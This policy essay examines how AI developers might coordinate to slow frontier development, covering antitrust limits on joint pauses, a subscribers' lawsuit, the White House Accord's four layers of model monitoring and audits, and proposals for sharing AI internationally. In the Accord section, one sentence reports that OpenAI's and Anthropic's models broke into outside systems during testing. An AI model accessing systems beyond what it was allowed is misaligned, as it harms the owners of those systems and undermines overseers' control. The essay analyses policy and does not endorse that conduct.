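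Amodei does believe in one reward, which is that responsible practices attract recruits. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". The reward is a club good, since a developer gets the recruits only by adopting the practice. But the evidence is his own experience, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If a practice made a developer lose its lead, the reward for adopting it would be weaker.

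### Too little, or only for show?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the November delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. This is a good objection to treating the delay as a signal to rivals, but it does not show that Anthropic invented the delay. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would have carried legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm the next delay. The 14-day wait is harder to police because it depends on which research counts as safety work, and Anthropic currently decides that.

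Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too little. He supposes that after recursive self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models might bring AI to a critical level. The 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. The legal version would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei says he wants. Even that is an upper limit, because developers could keep using older models for research while they waited.

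Other critics worry more about the proposed controls than about the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, told his followers that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI, and that large developers would write the rules to keep newcomers out. Rules that apply only at the frontier would at first burden the companies asking for them, but could protect those companies later, when newcomers caught up and had to meet standards the incumbents had shaped.

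Mowshowitz presses Amodei on whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If authoritarian states stopped too, his concern that they might get ahead would no longer apply, but his other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, still would. Anthropic's statement in June concerned a temporary pause, so the two positions can be reconciled. But a rival deciding whether to rely on that statement would want to know whether Anthropic would still pause once the statement's conditions were met.

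## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

The second step of Amodei's plan, in which rival developers agree on limits, may be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to build AI more slowly could count as one of those agreements. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Within a week, AI subscribers had sued his company and three others, claiming that they had already made a deal.

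### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to slow down does not violate it, even if its customers wanted a better model.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without asking why the parties made them. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are another. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output because, as Felstead points out, competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

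The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits are so likely to harm competition that courts ordinarily condemn them outright. Although the Court struck down the NCAA's limits on televised college football, it didn't condemn them outright, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to use that argument, since each can sell a model without any agreement with the others. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

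Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge who followed that precedent would count only benefits to competition and might give no weight to a lower risk of catastrophe.

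Developers may be able to agree on common safety tests without breaking antitrust law. Askell and colleagues observed that buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. A common test would let buyers compare models on safety, which would give developers one more thing to compete on. That argument seems unlikely to justify a pause, because a pause leaves buyers with fewer new models to compare.

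### Four kinds of agreement

The pacing proposals involve several kinds of cooperation, with very different legal risks.

| Agreement | What competitors would settle together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Which attacks and flaws to warn each other about | Lawful if they leave out commercial plans |
| Common tests | How to measure a danger | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
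| Common release conditions | What a model must pass before anyone sells it | Uncertain |
| Joint pause | When everyone stops work | Possibly illegal per se |

Cybersecurity offers a good precedent for sharing threat data. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a statement that companies could share information about cyber threats with little antitrust risk if the sharing was properly designed. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. AI developers could share newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards in much the same way, and they already share some safety information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

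The 2014 statement covers technical material, such as the signatures of known attacks, but not prices, costs, output or strategic plans. A company that hears about an attack from a rival can fix its own systems and go on competing as hard as before. An agreement to slow down, however, is about output and timing, so developers would have to discuss how fast each is going and when it plans to release its next model.

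Shared tests fall in between. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests they may have feared how regulators would react to anything more. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each company how far ahead its rival was.

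The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of the usual three times that loss. The act covers prototype testing, so a well-drafted agreement to run joint safety tests could qualify.

Release conditions are harder to classify. Suppose several developers publish a standard that a model should not go on sale until it refuses to help make biological weapons, and each decides for itself whether to follow it. That resembles ordinary standard-setting. If they instead promise each other not to release any model that fails, they have agreed to limit output, at least for those models. The joint research act would not help them, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Amodei's checkpoints would carry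 the same risk if developers agreed on them without a government order.

### Why a stronger pause is easier to attack

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, if one model failed a safety test, every developer working on similar models would pause. Felstead compares the legal risks of several versions. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and so little risk. If they all sign a formal agreement, a court may find it illegal per se. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

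A developer's promise to slow down if its rivals do is more believable when it has clear terms, outside checks and penalties for cheating. But those features also help a plaintiff prove that the competitors made an agreement and what they agreed to.

Two recent cases about hotel prices suggest how courts might view a shared auditor. In both, customers accused casino hotels of using shared software to coordinate their prices. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a Las Vegas case. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case from Atlantic City, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The Atlantic City customers alleged that the hotels gave the software private data, knew that their competitors did too, and largely followed its recommendations.

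Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private information. METR is examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could face a similar question if it helped them coordinate. Telling neither company anything about the other would be safest legally, but then neither would learn whether its rival had slowed down. A public statement that each had stayed below a ceiling would reveal less than a private briefing, though it could still help enforce an agreement to limit output.

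OpenAI might have legal trouble keeping its Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead thinks the two companies might then have made an illegal agreement to restrict output.

A developer may avoid cooperating even if it expects to win in court, because a case could take years and lead to further lawsuits. In the earlier game of conditional promises, two developers got 3 each if both slowed down and 1 each if both raced. Suppose that slowing down together gave each a one-in-three chance of having to pay damages of 6, three times the actual damages. Cooperation would then be worth 1 on average, no more than racing. If the law allowed only actual damages, each developer would risk paying 2 instead of 6, and cooperation would be worth about 2.3.

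### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July petition. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

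The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Nor do they claim that AI is safe. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The *Professional Engineers* decision supports their objection to competitors making this decision together, so the case would be serious if the companies had really agreed to slow down.

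The evidence that the executives agreed to slow down looks thin. Altman and Musk supported pacing only in general terms, and none of the executives is reported to have promised a particular limit on development. Google kept releasing new models that autumn, which a party to a slowdown would be unlikely to do. The petition is also weak evidence, because American courts generally protect competitors that jointly ask the government to act, even if they want a law that would restrict competition.

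The plaintiffs could point to companies that acted against their own commercial interests, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model in November. The Third Circuit gave some weight to such conduct in the Atlantic City case. A developer that slows down to show its rivals that it is serious might therefore create evidence against itself. But the court in California has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for the hotels in the Las Vegas case.

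The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation. Legal 500 reports that the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers might find it just as hard to prove which models they would have had without the alleged agreement.

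Legal 500's 8 November account of the AI case covers only its filing, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims by early December.

### What Washington said

Huamani reports that Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on common safety requirements. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

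On 7 October, however, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. This may be consistent with OpenAI's public position, because developers can discuss many safety problems under existing law but would have good reason to seek protection before agreeing on a common pace.

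Earlier in 2026, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that lawmakers still hoped in late November to pass it by the end of the year. It is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption.

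Speaking for himself on 15 September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who ran its Antitrust Division, said that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern, and alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Mondaq reports that the department was considering new guidance. But department officials had not told developers that they could agree on the pace of AI development.

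The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, with Ferguson voting against the withdrawal. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several people and organisations had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety in the new guidelines.

### Should Congress create a safe harbour?

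The case for a statute is that agencies can promise only how they will use their own powers. Judges may find agency guidance persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Congress could limit those lawsuits too.

Felstead suggests amending the joint research act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. The restrictions would be temporary, public and open to review, and might be allowed only after a dangerous capability is discovered. The amendment could protect a pause like the one Alaga and Schuett propose without giving AI companies a general exemption, which Felstead opposes. It would remove a legal penalty for slowing down together, but companies would still have to choose to do so.

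An American safe harbour would not protect developers in the European Union. EU competition law covers "concerted practices" as well as formal agreements. Mayer Brown notes, in discussing pricing software, that exchanging information may be enough for the European Commission to bring a case. Informal coordination could therefore be riskier for developers in the EU than in the United States.

But EU law is more flexible about justifications. It can permit even a serious restriction if the agreement promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be necessary and must not eliminate competition. Developers could argue that a pause met these conditions, although a pause that covered every leading company would probably fail the last one.

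Many American antitrust experts think existing law is enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes seven unnamed experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and only one was open to an exemption. Several wanted guidance or business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific proposal. To get a letter, a developer would have to say exactly what it planned to do, and the department could object to any part that went too far. One expert noted that agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law, which is useful when the technology moves quickly.

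This seems right for threat data and common tests. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. But a letter would not stop subscribers from suing over a pause, and a later administration could take a different view. The Antitrust Division's leadership has been unstable. Its head left in February 2026, and Omeed Assefi was acting head that spring. Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July, but Woodward was in charge by September.

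### Would an exemption protect incumbents?

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's proposal part of an effort by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Some lawmakers and smaller companies share his concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. One of the Chamber's experts said industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition.

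The danger is greatest with common tests and release conditions, because the companies that write them can choose requirements they already meet. The cost of testing can also burden small developers more than large ones. If a set of tests cost $50 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, but half for a newcomer with revenue of $100 million.

A pause might instead give smaller developers outside it time to catch up, which is one of Anthropic's worries about slowing down. Incumbents would therefore want a pause that covered everyone, including companies that posed no danger yet.

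The companies that paused could still gain at their customers' expense. They could keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones, with no fear that a rival would launch something better. In the prisoner's dilemma, this profit would raise R, the reward for joint cooperation, and make the pause easier to sustain. But antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of profit. It would also give developers an incentive to exaggerate a danger or prolong a pause after the danger had passed.

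This is a good reason to reject an open-ended exemption, or one that lets the largest developers decide who must stop. It is a weaker objection to a short pause that begins when an independent evaluator finds a dangerous capability and ends on terms the evaluator has already published. Even then, someone would have to make sure the tests did not require newcomers to copy an incumbent's methods.

### If the government set the pace

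One of the Chamber's experts argued that major AI developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate them in advance. A law could require developers to stop when their models reached certain capabilities. Felstead notes that companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring with each other. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

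The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would work this way, and a regulator could enforce it without proving a conspiracy. The subscribers suing his company do not object to asking for regulation either.

Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would still apply, because incumbents can lobby for rules that suit them, and even rules limited to frontier developers would eventually cover successful newcomers.

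Kasanmascheff reports that a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models. These might delay a release, but they would not by themselves set a common pace for developers. Without a law that set one, developers could still slow down alone or cooperate on safety work that left each free to race.

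## The White House Accord and earlier voluntary pledges

On 29 September 2026, while Congress was still considering safety legislation, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to check their own models and to let outsiders review those checks. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it contains nothing about slowing AI development.

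The companies largely wrote their own terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). He then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles the main companies could accept, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump.

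### Four layers of checks

The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer was involved.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agrees to four layers of "controls and audits".

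1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack into or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

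The first layer covers training as well as released models. This improves on testing a model just before release, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems during tests.

In the third layer, an auditor assesses only whether a company's controls operate as the company intends. If a company's only control against biological weapons were a short quiz for each new model, the auditor could confirm that every model had been given the quiz without judging whether any of them was safe. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing.

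The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord has no danger thresholds, so no test result obliges a company to stop training a model or keep it off the market. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee must make sure the company fixes it, but the company can keep using the model in the meantime. The original text also had no deadlines or penalties.

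The Accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. A board might learn a great deal about its own company while rivals learned nothing, and those rivals would be no more willing to slow down. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier are more useful for informing rivals because they can report to the public.

Leaving out the pace of AI development suited the administration. Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of Trump's new AI task force, argued in October that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

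### The first deadlines

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that two officials will run a working group on the Accord, and a third will build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems early. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. They did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

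On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

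These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised, but they mostly concern setting up the checks. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is still no date for completing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards, and no clear penalty for being late. The auditors may also start work up to a month before the companies have standards to audit against.

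By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to admit outside evaluators, who might count towards the third layer. This is weak evidence of the Accord's influence, because both companies had promised to do so before the Accord existed. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted at the time that the companies were already taking some of the other steps or had promised to.

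The government could still play some role in enforcement. Kupor suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. The FTC can also sue companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Ferguson, helps lead the task force. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit might therefore face more legal risk than one that openly missed a deadline.

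### The 2023 pledges

Joe Biden's administration had tried much the same approach three years earlier. In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They would

- test models before release, partly with independent experts,
- share information about managing risks,
- protect unreleased model weights from theft,
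- help outsiders find and report flaws,
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content,
- report publicly on what their models could and could not do,
- study the risks to society, and
- build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple later brought the total to 16. O'Brien and Miller reported at the start that the companies had not said who would audit them or hold them accountable.

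Researchers later scored the public conduct of all 16 companies on 30 indicators based on the eight promises. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six had signed in July and were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum.

The first signatories were mostly large developers that already had safety staff and published a lot about their models, so signing early may not have made them behave better. The scores measure whether a company's conduct matched its promises, and they can't establish whether it would have acted differently without those promises.

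The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Secrecy may partly explain the low scores, since a company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it disclosed nothing about it, but then nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its promise.

All of the Accord's six signatories except xAI had already promised outside testing in 2023. The companies intended those earlier promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Congress has not passed such a law, so the promises should still apply. The Accord adds board oversight and checks during training, but its four layers do not cover the theft of model weights or require public reports.

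### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, went further in one respect by promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and each company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

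| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Danger thresholds | None | Set by each company | None |
| Deadline | None for most steps | Framework due by February 2025 | None at first, some added in December |
| Duty to stop | None | If risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had a framework by the Paris summit, although xAI had only a draft. The promise to stop is harder to keep, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to weaken its own pause commitment is difficult to reconcile with it. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, so it may be able to avoid stopping without admitting that it broke its promise.

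### A reward for signing

Companies had several reasons to sign the Accord, including reputation. The day after the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence in the technology.

Another incentive was the government's goodwill, which can matter a lot to an AI developer. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. But this goodwill may depend more on a company's relations with the administration than on its safety work.

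The largest reward was probably a lower chance of binding regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the Accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but set no date or condition for doing so. Some threat of regulation remained. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act includes many of the Accord's principles, and that states have been passing their own laws, including one in Illinois that requires safety audits.

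A company gets most of these benefits when it signs, before anyone knows whether it will keep its promises. Suppose signing brings goodwill worth 2 and keeping the promises costs 1. A company that stays out gets 0, one that signs and keeps its promises gets 1, and one that signs and does nothing gets 2. Keeping the promises is the better choice only if a company that does nothing would lose its goodwill more than half the time. The chance of that is probably much lower, because audit reports go only to the board.

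A lower chance of regulation is also a weak reward because it is not limited to members, as a club good would be. Microsoft and Amazon promised nothing in the Accord, but they also benefit if Congress leaves the industry alone.

Even the signatories may not do enough to protect this shared benefit. Suppose that avoiding a strict law is worth 10 to each of the six companies, that keeping the promises costs each company 3, and that one company's failure to keep them would raise the chance of the law by 20 percentage points. A company that broke its promises would save 3 and lose an expected 2, so it would gain 1 overall. The other five would each lose an expected 2, or 10 in total.

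The government could fix this by giving signatories a reward it can withdraw. For example, it could buy AI services only from companies that had recently passed an audit against a published standard. This would give companies a continuing reason to keep their existing promises, but it wouldn't make them slow down unless the standard limited the pace of development.

### Sharing warnings about copied models

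Developers do cooperate without such a reward when cooperation protects their revenue. By April 2026, they were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about competitors that copied their models. A competitor can copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The competitor then gets some of the original's abilities without paying for most of the research.

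Suppose OpenAI catches a group of accounts doing this and closes them. The people behind the accounts may move to Anthropic's model and still produce a cheap competitor to both companies. OpenAI therefore benefits from warning Anthropic even if Anthropic never returns the favour. If a warning costs 0.1 to prepare and prevents 1 in lost sales for each company, OpenAI gains 0.9 by sending it, so the companies don't need to trust each other or be paid by a government to share warnings.

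The forum can also reserve its warnings for members, which makes them a club good. Sharing this kind of threat data carries little antitrust risk.

This cooperation may not slow the race. A leader that is harder to copy keeps its advantage longer, which makes being first more valuable. But a developer that pauses has less to fear from outsiders if they can't catch up by copying. The net effect is unclear, and the members can keep racing each other either way.

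Faisal reports that the forum will now also handle communication between the task force and the Accord's signatories. Its members have good reason to pass on news of a copier, but much less reason to report that one of their own audits has gone badly.

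## Chips for Peace: access to AI for states that accept safety rules

The companies that signed the White House Accord got most of their reward when they signed, and they could keep it even if they did nothing more. Governments may be able to make a better deal, because a few countries control the chips that all the others need to build frontier AI. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies share AI with countries that accept safety rules and cut off countries that break them. The title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech about the promise and danger of nuclear energy. O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, was also the lead author of *The Windfall Clause*.

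### Three commitments

Each member would first regulate frontier AI within its own borders, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and the agreement would not cover models without such capabilities. Governments would identify these developers by tracking who used the most computing power.

Second, the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, especially poorer ones. Third, members would act together to keep dangerous models, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

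These commitments support each other. Members share the benefits in return for following the rules, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. A country that loosened its rules to attract AI companies would lose access to the chips those companies needed.

O'Keefe thinks the threat is realistic because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print them.

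An international body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. O'Keefe does not expect governments to let such a body regulate their companies directly. The body's experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and powerful states would use their intelligence services to look for lapses. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion.

The proposal therefore has a duty, a check, a reward and a penalty, and few of the earlier pledges have all four. But the duty is to meet safety standards rather than to slow down, so two members that comply could still race each other.

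### What the club could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. The table applies that distinction to the main things a club could offer.

| Offer | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient become a rival? |
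|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Not much, unless the recipient copies the model from its answers |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Computing time in the giver's data centres | Yes | Not much if it only covers running existing models, but a lot if it covers training |
| Chips | Only future deliveries | Yes |
| Research know-how | No | Yes, unless it concerns only safety |
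| Money | Only future payments | Only if the recipient spends it on AI |
| Security guarantees | Yes, at a cost to the giver's reputation | Not much, and they may reduce its wish for powerful AI of its own |
| A seat in decisions | Depends on the treaty | Not technically, but it gives the recipient power over the giver |

A cautious provider could share a model that is one to three generations old, or a narrow model built for medicine. It could also filter the model's answers or limit its speed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended giving partners useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing power of their own.

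O'Keefe would let recipients choose among subsidised access to AI, help adapting models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running those models, training for local experts, and cash. He warns that a badly designed programme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received.

Access over the internet looks ideal to the giver but may look risky to the recipient, because a country that closed its own AI programme in return would depend entirely on the giver's goodwill. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that if China stopped developing advanced AI, the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology to itself, leaving China with little to show for its restraint. The essay concludes that the United States might have to share power to get a concession that large.

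### When a leader gains by sharing know-how

In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for conditions under which a leading state would choose to share know-how with a rival. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them.

In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, do research on AI. Each discovery brings a regular income. A state gets all of it if it alone has the discovery, and the two states split it if both do. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Any new discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race and permanently benefits the winner and harms the loser. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

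The two states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

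In Stafford and Trager's example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative. The payoff is 1 per period for winning and −4 for losing, measured in units of one period's research cost. The figures below follow from these assumptions.

| Gap, in discoveries | What the leader saves by withholding one discovery | What the resulting race costs the leader | Laggard's payoff from the deal | Laggard's payoff from racing | Result |
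|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 11.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 | Race |
| 2 | 8.6 | 9.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Sharing |
| 3 | 8.6 | 8.1 | −2.4 | −8.2 | Race |

Both sides prefer sharing only when the gap is 2, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of 1, the laggard refuses the deal because it has a good enough chance of winning the race. At a gap of 3, the leader would rather keep its discoveries because it has so little to fear from a race. The laggard's payoff from the deal is negative because it expects to lose in the end, but at a gap of 2 it would do even worse by racing.

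Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the harm from losing were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but there would be no gap at which the leader was worried enough to share. The Goldilocks effect also requires frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one of them is transformative, and moderate income from ordinary AI. If that income is too high, no gap leads to a deal, because both states want to do their own research and the leader wants to keep its results.

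If ordinary AI brings in very little, a state that is far behind drops out of the race on its own. Sharing AI with that state could then backfire, because the leader would be helping it stay near the frontier when it no longer posed a threat.

### Why money may not work as well

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the laggard would then fall further behind with every discovery, until it could no longer race effectively and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing before then, and a leader that expected that would stop paying even earlier. By the same reasoning, the two states may be unable to make the deal at all. A single large payment wouldn't solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

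Payments work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing fails. They tend to break down when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Sharing works in those cases because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats.

Access over the internet probably has the same weakness as money. A state that only uses a model doesn't learn to build one. This makes the access safe for the giver, but the state's threat to return to the race weakens over time, which makes the giver's promise harder to believe.

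Stafford and Trager find that sharing can sometimes work without good inspections. A deal can hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, when transformative AI is distant or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery on a fixed schedule.

The model also favors the idea by assuming that the leader knows exactly what it is giving away and that the discoveries it shares never cause accidents. The limit of two states also helps the idea, because a real club would include many states that were never going to race. Those states might join for cheap AI, but giving it to them would not slow the race between the leaders.

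### The nuclear bargain

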